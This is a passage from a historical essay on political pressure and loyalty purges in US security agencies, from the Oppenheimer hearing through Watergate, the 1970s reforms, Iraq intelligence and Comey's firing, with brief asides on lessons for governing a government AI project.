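In November 1953 William Borden, who until that summer had been the top staff member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden based the accusation on his own reading of the file and had no new evidence. Eisenhower doubted the charge, but he ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secrets while officials looked into it. Senator Joseph McCarthy was then at the height of his influence, and the White House did not want him to take up the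 case first.

In December Strauss told Oppenheimer that he could resign quietly or face charges. Oppenheimer chose a hearing. The letter of charges cited both the Atomic Energy Act and Eisenhower's new order. Most of it dealt with his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, but it also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb even after Truman had approved it.

At Strauss's request, the FBI tapped Oppenheimer's home phone in Princeton from January 1954. It sent Strauss reports on Oppenheimer's conversations, including those with his lawyers. When one FBI agent worried about listening to the calls with lawyers, headquarters told him to continue. The AEC's side therefore knew much of the defense's strategy in advance.

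Strauss also picked the three members of the hearing board: Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, an industrialist; and Ward Evans, a chemist. They spent the week before the hearing reading the FBI file with Roger Robb, the lawyer who would argue against Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked to join them, but the board refused. Garrison had at first decided not to apply for a security clearance and changed his mind too late, so he had to leave the room when secret matters came up. Robb could surprise Oppenheimer with documents that Garrison had never seen.

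The hearing took nearly four weeks in April and May. The physicist Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, testified that he considered Oppenheimer loyal but would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands. The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. All three members found Oppenheimer loyal, and the majority praised his discretion with secrets. But the majority objected to his disregard for security rules, his lack of candor and his "disturbing" conduct over the hydrogen bomb. They thought more enthusiasm from him would have encouraged other scientists to join the work. Evans dissented, calling the decision "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country".

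The commission then voted four to one against Oppenheimer on June 29, the day before his contract expired. Strauss wrote the majority opinion, which dropped his position on the hydrogen bomb as a reason and relied on "fundamental defects" of character and on his associations. Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the commission, dissented. Truman had appointed two of the four commissioners who voted against Oppenheimer, so the change of party in the White House does not fully explain the decision.

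### The security argument

Oppenheimer's record contained one seriously damaging episode. Early in 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier told him that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused but did not report the approach for months. When he did, he told Army security officers a false story about several contacts and withheld Chevalier's name until Groves ordered him to give it. He admitted in 1954 that he had made the story up. He had also dined with Chevalier in Paris only weeks before Strauss presented the charges.

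Defenders of the decision point out that a clearance is a judgment about risk, so the government need not prove a crime to refuse one. Many obscure employees had lost their jobs over weaker associations, and it is hard to see why a famous man should have faced an easier test. Groves himself testified that, as he read the 1946 act, he would not clear Oppenheimer. Later research partly supports the defenders' doubts about Oppenheimer's candor. In *Spies* (2009), John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev conclude from Soviet intelligence records that he was not a spy, but they believe he had been a secret member of the Communist Party, which he always denied.

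The AEC had known about Oppenheimer's lie about Chevalier since 1947, when it reviewed his file and cleared him, with Strauss among the commissioners. The lie might have been reason enough to reject a new applicant, but the main changes since 1947 were the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb and the stricter standard. The AEC also didn't need a ruling to stop using him. As the physicist Isidor Rabi told the board, "If you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire a day after the ruling anyway, so the wish to discredit his advice explains the wiretaps and the four-week hearing better than the security risk does.

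Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department inherited the AEC's work, vacated the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer in December 2022. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) cites a "flawed process" that broke the commission's own regulations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Oppenheimer directed during the war, the ruling had nothing to do with mishandled secrets. The Supreme Court reversed John Service's firing after six years because of broken procedures, but Oppenheimer never went to court, and the decision against him stood until 55 years after his death.

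### Removal by clearance

Strauss could end Oppenheimer's work on the atomic program without firing him, by having his security clearance revoked. A clearance is permission to see secret information, and a person who loses it can no longer work in a secret program, whatever his contract or title. Revoking a clearance works against outside advisers and contractors as well as employees. It creates no vacancy for the Senate to fill, and the evidence can stay secret.

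The courts have mostly declined to limit the government's power over security clearances. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled against a contractor clearance program that gave people no chance to confront their accusers, and later rules gave them fuller hearings. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board may not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. A government AI project would presumably rely on clearances too, and its leaders could use them to exclude a safety expert who objected to their plans.

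The AEC's structure did little to stop this. The rule that commissioners could be removed only for cause also protected Strauss. Having five commissioners led to a published dissent, which has some value, but it did not change the result. Congressional oversight made matters worse, since the accuser had learned what was in the file while working for the joint committee. A commission is often proposed as a model for governing AI. This case suggests that its members would need independent evidence, because Strauss's colleagues judged a record that his side had largely assembled.

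Still, no faction took over the AEC. Rabi, who had also opposed the crash program, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee and kept the post until 1956. In 1959 the Senate rejected Strauss's nomination as secretary of commerce, partly because of how he had treated Oppenheimer.

Historians disagree about how much the Oppenheimer case changed scientific advice. In *American Prometheus* (2005), Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin argue that scientists learned they could serve the government only as experts on narrow technical questions, not as critics of policy. Storrs describes a similar effect across the civil service, where the number of applicants fell sharply and was slow to recover. But after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower brought scientists, including Rabi, into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Zuoyue Wang's history of the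 committee, *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008), shows that its members often warned presidents about what technology could not do. They also helped make the case for a nuclear test ban. The Oppenheimer case did not silence scientists for good, but their influence again depended on a president who wanted to hear them. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defense and a supersonic airliner.

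## Nixon, the congressional inquiries and the rules of the 1970s

Hoover's death in May 1972 gave Richard Nixon his first chance to choose the head of the FBI. As acting director he chose L. Patrick Gray, a Justice Department official and longtime Nixon supporter who had never worked at the bureau. On June 17, police arrested five burglars in the Democratic National Committee's offices at the Watergate complex in Washington. The burglars were working for Nixon's re-election campaign, and FBI agents soon began tracing the money behind the operation.

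### The CIA and the Watergate money

The White House had drawn the CIA into political work a year earlier. In July 1971 John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, asked the CIA's deputy director, General Robert Cushman, to help E. Howard Hunt, a retired CIA officer whom the White House had hired. Cushman had worked for Nixon in the 1950s, and Ehrlichman later called him "Nixon's man over there". Cushman had his staff give Hunt a disguise and false papers without asking what they were for. Hunt later helped plan a burglary at the office of the psychiatrist of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

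The CIA stopped helping Hunt that August, after he asked for a secretary and a telephone answering service (Usowski, 2022, *The White House, Richard Helms, and Watergate*). But when the White House asked for a psychological profile of Ellsberg, the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told the agency's psychologists to go ahead, even though they objected that Ellsberg was an American citizen. Helms later said he should have refused.

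On June 23, 1972, Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, told him that the FBI was "not under control" because Gray did not know how to control it. Haldeman proposed that General Vernon Walters, who had just replaced Cushman at the CIA, tell Gray to stay out of the matter. The idea came from John Mitchell, who had helped Hoover stop the Huston Plan as attorney general and now ran Nixon's campaign. Nixon agreed at once, according to the transcript in the Miller Center's *The Smoking Gun* (2023).

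Haldeman and Ehrlichman called in Helms and Walters the same day. Helms told them the CIA had no connection with the break-in, but he did not object when Haldeman sent Walters to see Gray. Helms later guessed they had picked Walters because he owed them his job. Walters told Gray that pushing the inquiry "south of the border" could expose CIA operations, although he knew of none in danger. Gray postponed an interview with Manuel Ogarrio, a Mexican lawyer whose name was on four of the checks, and let the rest of the investigation continue.

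On June 26 the White House counsel, John Dean, also asked whether the CIA could pay the burglars' bail. He wanted the agency to pay their salaries in prison too, out of covert action funds, according to *Vernon Walters Memorandum* (Walters, 1972). Walters refused and warned that the story would leak. The next day he said that Helms would also have to clear any payment with the CIA's oversight committees in Congress. By June 28 Dean agreed that involving the CIA was unacceptable. The dates come from Broe's CIA chronology, *Memo to Mr. Colby from WV. Broe re Chronological Summary*.

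Walters and Helms were not especially brave. When Dean asked for suggestions, Walters said it might be plausible to blame the break-in on Cuban exiles. Helms wrote to Walters on June 28 that the FBI should "desist from expanding this investigation" into areas that might touch CIA operations. William Colby, a later CIA director, defended the memo to a senator in the CIA's *Memorandum for Deputy Director Walters from Director Richard Helms* (1973), arguing that Helms only wanted to prevent a fishing expedition by an FBI office that leaked. Colby had a point, since Helms had told Gray the day before that the CIA had no interest in Ogarrio. But to protect his agency, Helms made much the same request that the White House had made to protect itself.

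On July 5 Gray said he would go ahead with the interviews unless Walters put the national security objection in writing. Walters refused the next morning, and said he would ask to see the president if anyone ordered him to write such a letter. Gray ordered the interviews as soon as Walters had left. That day he warned Nixon of an attempt to interfere with the investigation, according to Time's *Watergate I*.

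The White House had delayed one part of the case by almost two weeks. Gray's request for a letter had an effect similar to that of Hoover's insistence on signed approval for the Huston Plan's methods, because officials who would pass on an improper request in conversation would not sign one.

### Gray's year as acting director

Gray gave way on other things. He sent FBI files on the case to Dean, who was helping to run the cover-up, and he burned papers from Hunt's White House safe after Dean and Ehrlichman asked him to destroy them. But he refused repeated demands to fire Mark Felt, the bureau's second-ranking official, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Chief at Start of Watergate Says He Defied Repeated Calls*. The White House suspected that Felt was talking to the press, and he was in fact the *Washington Post* source known as "Deep Throat".

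Nixon nominated Gray as permanent director in early 1973. At his confirmation hearing, Gray admitted that he had given Dean the files. Nixon called Dean's request "completely proper and necessary" in The American Presidency Project's *Statement About Intention To Withdraw the Nomination of L. Patrick Gray III*, but withdrew the nomination on April 5. Gray resigned later that month, after the burning of Hunt's papers became public. The confirmation process exposed him, but he had run the FBI for most of a year as acting director before the Senate could question him.

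Felt is also hard to treat as a hero. In 1978 a grand jury indicted him and Gray for authorizing illegal break-ins during the hunt for the Weather Underground, a radical group that had bombed government buildings. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gray. A jury convicted Felt, and President Ronald Reagan pardoned him.

### The Saturday Night Massacre

The Senate Judiciary Committee would confirm Elliot Richardson as the next attorney general in May 1973 only if he appointed a special prosecutor for Watergate, as Lawfare's *Could Trump Remove Special Counsel Robert Mueller?* recounts. Richardson chose Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, and issued a regulation that allowed Cox's removal only for "extraordinary improprieties".

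Cox subpoenaed nine of Nixon's White House tapes, and an appeals court ordered Nixon to hand them over. On October 19 Nixon offered written summaries instead. Senator John Stennis would check them against the tapes with help from only one White House lawyer, according to *An Original Model of the Independent Counsel Statute*. Cox rejected the offer.

The next day, a Saturday, Nixon ordered Richardson to fire Cox. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the department's third-ranking official, became acting attorney general and fired Cox. Bork believed the president had the authority to give the order, and Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to stay so that the department would still have a leader. FBI agents sealed the prosecutors' offices that night.

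The refusals delayed Cox's removal by only a few hours, but they showed the public that Nixon's own appointees thought the order was wrong. Under public pressure Nixon gave the court some of the tapes, and the House began its first serious impeachment inquiry in more than a century, as The Harvard Crimson noted. Within two weeks Bork had to appoint a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. In July 1974 Jaworski won a unanimous Supreme Court ruling that Nixon had to hand over more tapes, including the one from June 23, 1972. Most of Nixon's remaining supporters in Congress abandoned him when they read the transcript of that tape, and he resigned in August.

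In *Nader v. Bork*, Judge Gesell (1973) had meanwhile held that Cox's firing was illegal. Richardson's regulation bound the department until the department properly repealed it, and the government admitted that Cox had done nothing improper. Bork had abolished the prosecutor's office three days after the firing and recreated it less than three weeks later under nearly the same rule, a reversal the judge called "simply a ruse". The judge did not reinstate Cox, who had not asked for his job back. An appeals court later vacated the ruling as moot.

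Gesell also held that the promises to the Senate about Cox's independence had no legal effect. If Congress wanted to protect a prosecutor, he wrote, it could pass a law.

The Saturday Night Massacre meets the tests for a loyalty purge more clearly than any other case of the decade. Nixon removed Cox for trying to enforce a court order against him, and removed Ruckelshaus for refusing to fire Cox. Nixon still failed to take control of the investigation, because judges, Congress and the press could see what he had done.

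### Purge or economy at the CIA

Nixon dismissed Helms at Camp David on November 20, 1972, two weeks after winning re-election. Intel Today's *On This Day — Nixon Dismisses CIA Director Richard Helms* (2019) quotes Colby's later remark that Helms had "paid the price" for refusing the White House over Watergate. Most CIA staff believed the same.

But Nixon had wanted change at the CIA since before the break-in. James Schlesinger, a White House budget official, had reported in March 1971 that intelligence cost far too much for what it produced. In November 1971 Nixon directed Helms to coordinate all the intelligence agencies and cut their spending. Helms did little. He drew the staff for this work only from the CIA, and the Church Committee found that he halved its planned size. A newspaper article of the time, Welles's *Why Mr. Helms left CIA*, attributed the dismissal to Nixon's wish to reorganize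 the bureaucracy. A president may fairly remove an official who ignores a lawful order for a year. Nixon also had less respectable motives. According to Moran's *Nixon's Axe Man* (2017), he blamed the CIA for his defeat in the 1960 election, and complained in May 1972 that its staff came mainly from the Ivy League and Georgetown society.

Nixon sent Schlesinger to replace Helms in February 1973. Schlesinger reportedly told the CIA's senior managers, "I'm here to make sure you don't screw Richard Nixon." He then began cutting staff heavily, mostly in the branch that ran spies and covert operations. *The Big Shake-Up in a Gentlemen's Club*, a contemporary article in Time, reported that he had ordered out 600 of the agency's 18,000 employees and expected to remove 400 more by the end of the year. Later estimates run from 630 to about 2,000. Moran puts the cut at nearly 7 percent of the workforce,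 which would be roughly 1,200 people.

There was a good case for a smaller CIA. The agency had grown during the Vietnam War, which the United States had just left, and older officers were blocking the promotion of younger ones. Schlesinger seems to have chosen whom to cut largely by age and length of service. He would look at a list and say that twenty years was long enough, which was harsh but did little to single out political opponents. But Nixon had asked in 1971 for a 25 percent cut to "get rid of the disloyal types", and Schlesinger reportedly called the operations branch "Helms' Praetorian Guard". The cuts were a real effort to economize, but the president also wanted them as a purge, and the staff experienced them as one. Robert Gates, then a junior analyst and later CIA director, recalled that younger officers feared for their own jobs.

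The treatment of the CIA's analysts is more worrying. In June 1973 Schlesinger dismissed John Huizenga, who chaired the board that oversaw the agency's main forecasts. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, disliked those forecasts, which often contradicted him. That September Colby, who succeeded Schlesinger, abolished the office that wrote them. Its replacement wrote estimates to order for the White House's National Security Council. Kissinger also complained, fairly, that the old office hedged so as never to be clearly wrong.

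Yet Schlesinger did not bring the CIA under Nixon's control. In February 1973 Dean asked Schlesinger to get back material about Watergate that the agency had sent to the Justice Department, but Walters told Dean that the CIA could not do it.

Admiral Stansfield Turner, whom President Jimmy Carter appointed in 1977, made cuts that look similar but pass the tests much better. He eliminated 820 positions in the operations branch over two years, 649 through attrition, 154 through involuntary retirement and 17 through firing, according to the Naval Intelligence Professionals' *TAPS ADM Stansfield Turner, USN Ret* (2018). Time's *Spooked Spooks at the CIA* reports that he had inherited a plan to cut about 1,400 over five years, so he chose a smaller, faster cut.

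Turner also used a published method. Officers lost points for poor fitness reports and low rankings by the agency's evaluation boards, and a panel made rare exceptions for unusual skills. Turner (1977), in *Statement by Admiral Stansfield Turner, Director of Central Intelligence*, told Congress that he had found no bias based on "agreement with current management" and denied that the White House had ordered the cuts. This is his own account, and he weakened it by giving different reasons for the cuts. He first blamed a surplus left over from Vietnam, but officers replied that Schlesinger had already removed it, as Time reported. He then said that satellites and other technology had reduced the need for agents.

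Turner also handled the dismissals badly. On October 31, 1977, 212 employees received photocopied notices, and the press called it the "Halloween massacre". Some officers thought he bore them a personal grudge, and critics argued that the CIA was losing its most experienced people. These are serious complaints about management, but there is little sign that he was selecting for loyalty.

### The Church and Pike inquiries

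Schlesinger unintentionally started the decade's largest investigation of the CIA. In May 1973 he learned from the *Washington Post* that the agency had helped Hunt. He was furious that his staff had not told him, and ordered every employee to report any past or present activity that might have broken the CIA's charter. The replies filled 693 pages, which became known as the "Family Jewels". They covered assassination plots, drug experiments on unwitting Americans and Operation CHAOS, a program of spying on the antiwar movement.

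Colby gave the list to a few members of Congress, who kept it to themselves. The reporter Seymour Hersh revealed the domestic spying in *The New York Times* in December 1974. President Gerald Ford set up a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, and each chamber of Congress created an investigating committee in early 1975. Senator Frank Church led the Senate committee. Representative Otis Pike took over the House inquiry that summer, after the first House committee collapsed in a quarrel over its chairman.

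The two committees had different aims, and Church's mainly investigated abuses. It examined the FBI's COINTELPRO, and its staff uncovered that telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of Americans' international telegrams since 1945. The committee confirmed that CIA officers had plotted to kill Fidel Castro, but could not establish whether any president had ordered it. Officials had deliberately kept such orders vague so that presidents could deny them.

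Pike's committee asked what intelligence cost and whether it worked, and criticized the agencies for failing to foresee events such as the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The committee fought the White House over secret documents. In January 1976 the House voted not to publish the committee's report without the president's clearance, but the *Village Voice* soon printed a leaked copy.

Church had suggested early on that the CIA might have behaved like a rogue elephant, but Pike's committee concluded that the agency had been highly responsive to presidents and their national security advisers. The evidence supports Pike's conclusion for most covert action abroad, while Church's description fits much of what Hoover's FBI did at home. The difference matters because closer supervision from above helps against an agency that ignores its superiors, but not against one that obeys an improper order from the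 president.

In November 1975, in the middle of the inquiries, Ford dismissed Colby and Schlesinger, who was by then secretary of defense. Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's chief of staff, replaced Schlesinger. Kissinger gave up his post as national security adviser but remained secretary of state. Ford said he wanted his own team. Schlesinger had quarreled with him over the defense budget, and some of Ford's aides thought Colby had told Congress too much.

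Ford chose George H. W. Bush, a former chairman of the Republican National Committee, to lead the CIA. Senators worried that Bush would use the agency for politics or treat it as a step toward higher office, and they confirmed him only after Ford promised not to make him his running mate in 1976. Choosing a former party chairman was a warning sign, but Bush's conduct was mostly reassuring. He worked with the new Senate intelligence committee and became popular with career officers. Overall, Ford seems to have been choosing people he could work with, though later directors probably also took Colby's removal as a warning against being too open.

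### The new rules

Congress and the executive branch responded to the scandals with a set of new rules. Some are laws, which a president cannot repeal alone.

| Rule | Abuse behind it | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent intelligence committees (Senate 1976, House 1977) | Secret operations that a few friendly chairmen had not wanted to examine | Resolution of each chamber |
| Attorney general's guidelines for the FBI (1976) | Endless investigations of lawful political groups | Order of the attorney general |
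| Single ten-year term for FBI directors (1976) | Hoover's 48 years in office and Gray's dependence on the White House | Statute |
| Foreign intelligence surveillance court (1978) | Wiretaps that officials approved without a judge | Statute |
| Inspector General Act (1978) | Fraud and waste that agency heads overlooked or hid | Statute |
| Independent counsel (1978) | Nixon's removal of Cox | Statute, expired in 1999 |

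The permanent committees gave Congress the staff and security clearances to question intelligence officials. A 1980 law required the agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". But the committees cannot veto an operation or a firing, and they depend on the agencies for most of what they know.

Attorney General Edward Levi wrote the FBI guidelines. To open a full domestic security investigation, agents now needed specific facts suggesting that a person or group was or might be involved in violence that broke federal law. The guidelines also limited how long preliminary inquiries could last. The FBI's open-ended investigation of Martin Luther King's adviser could not have continued under these rules.

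The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act created a court of federal judges selected by the chief justice. To wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government normally had to show the court probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The judges could not approve a tap on an American solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects. However, the court hears only the government's side, and the act did not cover burglaries or other physical searches until Congress added them in 1994.

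The Inspector General Act placed inspectors general in twelve departments and agencies, but Congress left out the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the CIA, and brought them in only between 1982 and 1989. The president could remove an inspector general for any reason, as long as he told Congress the reason.

The independent counsel law was the most direct response to Nixon's firing of Cox. A panel of judges appointed the counsel, and the attorney general could remove the counsel only for cause. Congress let the law expire in 1999 (Entin 2012, *Learning the Right Lesson from Watergate*). By then both parties resented long and expensive investigations of their own presidents.

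A 1968 law required the Senate to confirm Hoover's successors as FBI director. A 1976 law limited directors to a single ten-year term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director* (2017). Ten years is longer than two presidential terms, so a director would normally serve more than one president. The limit keeps a director from staying for decades, as Hoover did, but it doesn't stop a president from replacing a director with a loyalist like Gray, because the president can still fire the director at will. The National Constitution Center's *How independent is the FBI's director* describes a common belief that the president needs a cause such as misconduct to fire the director. President Bill Clinton cited only a loss of confidence when he fired William Sessions in 1993, after an ethics inquiry.

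Several other protections were only executive norms. Ford banned political assassination by executive order, which any later president could revoke. In 1978 Attorney General Griffin Bell limited contacts between the White House and Justice Department lawyers about particular cases, and later administrations kept versions of that policy by choice. Presidents of both parties mostly judged that openly discarding such norms would do them too much political harm, until the firings that began in 2025 tested the norms. Levi's guidelines were not permanent either. Congress considered a statutory charter for the FBI in 1979 and 1980 but never passed one, and Reagan's attorney general loosened the guidelines in 1983.

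## Disputes over politicization from 1981 to 2024

Ronald Reagan's presidency tested the rules of the 1970s. His CIA director, William Casey, had managed his 1980 campaign and was a member of his cabinet. The law required the agencies to keep Congress's intelligence committees informed, but in January 1986 Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told Casey not to notify them. National Security Council staff ran the sales and passed some of the profits to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had barred the intelligence agencies from arming.

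At least one warning reached the top of the CIA. In August 1986 Charles Allen, a senior officer, told the agency's head of analysis, Richard Kerr, that the Americans seemed to be overcharging the Iranians for arms and that the extra money might be going to the Contras. Kerr said he mentioned this to Robert Gates, the deputy director, who later could not recall the conversation, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates to Be Director of Central Intelligence* (1991). Despite the duty to inform Congress, the officials who knew kept quiet, and Congress found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine had reported the arms sales.

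### Pressure on analysts

Gates ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986. The Iran-Contra scandal ended his first nomination as director in 1987. When President George H. W. Bush nominated him again in 1991, three former specialists on the Soviet Union accused him of slanting estimates to please the strongly anti-Soviet Casey (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

The Senate committee first heard testimony on the charge in closed session and then decided to hear it in public. It asked whether Gates had ordered changes that the evidence did not support, held back reports to reduce their influence, or intimidated analysts into silence. Its investigators interviewed about 80 analysts.

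Melvin Goodman, a former division chief in the CIA's Soviet office, testified that Gates had "pandered to Casey's agenda", according to Time. Jennifer Glaudemans, another former analyst, described a "culture of fear" in the division (the Los Angeles Times' *Some Democrats on Panel Turn Against Gates*). After the hearings, a third former analyst, Wayne Limberg, told the committee in a sworn statement that Gates had requested a report on Soviet aid to the Third World in 1986 and then rejected it because it concluded that the aid was declining (the Los Angeles Times' *Testimony Supports Claim That Gates Politicized Data*, 1991).

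Gates answered the specific charges with dates, records and other officers' accounts. Goodman had testified that Casey's successor, William Webster, commissioned a secret investigation of Gates. Senator Warren Rudman produced a letter in which Webster denied this, but Goodman stood by his claim. The committee backed Gates by 11 votes to 4, and the Senate confirmed him by 64 to 31.

Limberg's account is more damaging than the general talk of fear because it concerns a particular report that Gates had ordered. But a manager may reject a draft because he thinks it is wrong, and a few such cases do not prove that Gates was serving Casey. The testimony is better evidence that some analysts believed certain conclusions were unwelcome, which can distort analysis even if no one gives an order. In *Guarding Against Politicization*, a speech to CIA staff, Gates (1992) acknowledged that even the perception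 of tainted analysis was deeply troubling. The agency appointed an ombudsman to hear complaints about politicization.

The same difficulty came up over Iraq, with far worse consequences. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

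The Senate Intelligence Committee's unanimous report of July 2004 found no evidence that officials had tried to "coerce, influence or pressure" analysts into changing their judgments on these weapons, or that Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA had that effect, according to the text on OnTheIssues. A presidential commission agreed in 2005 but added that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage skepticism. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, read the Senate report as clearing the administration of political influence over the analysis.

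Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of Iraq from 2000 to 2005, disagreed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) highlighted his disclosure that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. Pillar argued that the White House had decided on war for other reasons and used intelligence to win support for it. He also wrote that drafts that suited the policy passed the agencies' own review more easily than drafts that did not. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* countered that he was describing politicization by the intelligence community itself. It did happen within the agencies, but the reviewers presumably favored those drafts because they knew what the White House wanted.

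The political scientist Joshua Rovner distinguishes between direct and indirect politicization. Direct politicization means bullying analysts into supplying the desired answer. Indirect politicization works through subtler signals about which answers are welcome and what happens to people who give others, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) explains. Rovner (2012) blamed the Iraq estimates on a complete collapse of relations between the agencies and policymakers, and argued that pressure changed how the agencies presented their worst-case scenarios.

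If Rovner is right, the official inquiries could not settle the matter by asking analysts whether they had been pressured, because an analyst who has absorbed a signal may sincerely say no. But this also makes the theory hard to refute, so it needs other evidence, and some exists. In a statement attached to the 2004 report, three Democratic senators wrote that the CIA's ombudsman had described the administration's "hammering" on Iraq as harder than anything he had seen in 32 years. The public version of the estimate also left out many of the doubts in the secret version.

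But governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had banned weapons, so an honest analyst could have made the same mistake. CIA analysts also resisted the claim that Iraq had an operational alliance with al-Qaeda, despite hard pressure from the administration. Pentagon officials then wrote their own analysis of the alleged alliance and briefed it to the White House, a clear case of officials bypassing an institution because they disliked its conclusion.

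The estimate did not cause the war either. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* points out that Democrats in Congress requested it after the public campaign for war had begun, and only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at it before they voted. Indirect pressure probably made the agencies more confident in a mistaken judgment they would have reached anyway.

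### The resignation threat of March 2004

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect some Americans' international communications, along with bulk records of phone calls and internet traffic, without orders from the surveillance court that Congress had created in 1978. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, and the attorney general certified each renewal as lawful. For most of the first two years, the certification rested on the opinions of one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo. The White House had kept the program secret from nearly all his colleagues.

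Yoo's successors read his opinions and decided that parts of the program lacked an adequate legal basis. They also found a "gap" between what Bush had authorized and what the NSA was doing, according to History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown*. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital, his deputy, James Comey, took over his powers and refused to certify the program's next renewal.

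On March 10 the White House called congressional leaders to an emergency meeting in the Situation Room, according to a timeline by the digital rights group EFF. That evening the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, but Comey raced there and arrived first. Ashcroft refused to sign and said that Comey was the attorney general now. FBI director Robert Mueller arrived soon after, and his notes support Comey's account (Truthdig's *FBI Chief’s Notes Tell of Ashcroft Hospital Scene*).

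Bush renewed the program the next day anyway, with Gonzales certifying it in place of the attorney general. Comey and Mueller threatened to resign because they believed the program was illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*, and several senior Justice Department lawyers were ready to follow. On March 12 Bush spoke to each man alone and agreed to change the program. A week later he withdrew the authority to collect internet records in bulk. The NSA had a week to stop the collection and block access to the records it already held, according to a leaked report by the agency's inspector general that EFF quotes.

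This refusal changed the president's decision without anyone having to leave, unlike those of the Saturday Night Massacre. Bush was eight months from an election, and the resignations would have exposed a secret program. He wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that he had thought of the 1973 crisis. That precedent therefore seems to have helped restrain him where Congress had not.

The victory was narrow, because the collection of internet records resumed that July under an order from the surveillance court and the NSA kept tapping Americans' international calls without warrants. The public did not learn of the wiretapping until *The New York Times* reported it in December 2005. Inspectors general from five agencies later reviewed the whole program, but their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* could include only part of their findings because many aspects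 of the program were still classified.

The threat worked because the officials who objected knew about the program, held posts the president could not quietly do without, and were willing to leave together. The White House had delayed their objection for more than two years by controlling who knew about the program. If a president told only one compliant lawyer and a few engineers about an AI system's secret instructions, a similar mass refusal might never start.

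### Removals from 1993 to 2020

Bill Clinton's dismissal of FBI director William Sessions in July 1993 passes most of the tests for ordinary management. In January, before Clinton took office, the Justice Department's ethics office reported that Sessions used FBI aircraft for personal trips and had the government pay for a fence at his home. Sessions denied wrongdoing and blamed enemies in the bureau. Attorney General Janet Reno recommended his removal. Clinton replaced him with Louis Freeh, a federal judge and former FBI agent, who later pressed for an independent counsel to investigate Clinton's own campaign fundraising.

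The departures from the CIA under Porter Goss are harder to judge. Goss, a Republican congressman who had once been a CIA officer, became director in September 2004. Many Republicans believed CIA officials were leaking gloomy assessments of Iraq to hurt Bush's chances of re-election. Goss brought several aides from Congress, and they soon quarreled with the agency's veterans. In November the head of the spying branch, Stephen Kappes, and his deputy, Michael Sulick, resigned after Goss's chief of staff told Kappes to get rid of Sulick. The agency's deputy director left around the same time, and its head of analysis, Jami Miscik, followed a few months later.

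Goss sent the staff a memo that month telling them to "support the administration and its policies in our work". The memo also told them to report intelligence as they saw it, and Goss's defenders read it as a reminder that civil servants should not campaign against the government. That rule is reasonable, but supporting policies is not normally an intelligence officer's job, and an analyst who had just watched his superiors leave could easily have taken the memo as a warning.

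Some facts count against calling this a full loyalty purge. The CIA lost experienced people, but no faction captured it. Goss had criticized the spying branch's performance before he took over, which gave him a reason to change its leaders, and he replaced Kappes with another career officer, Jose Rodriguez. But his choice for the agency's third-ranking post, Kyle Foggo, later pleaded guilty to fraud over CIA contracts. Goss resigned in May 2006, and his successor, General Michael Hayden, brought Kappes back as deputy director.

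On May 9, 2017, Donald Trump fired Comey, whom Obama had made FBI director in 2013. The administration released a memo in which Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein criticized Comey for speaking publicly about the investigation of Hillary Clinton's emails during the 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later also faulted Comey's conduct in that case, calling it insubordinate. But two days after the firing, Trump told NBC that he would have fired Comey whatever Rosenstein recommended, and that he had been thinking of "this Russia thing", meaning the FBI's investigation of links between Russia and his campaign.

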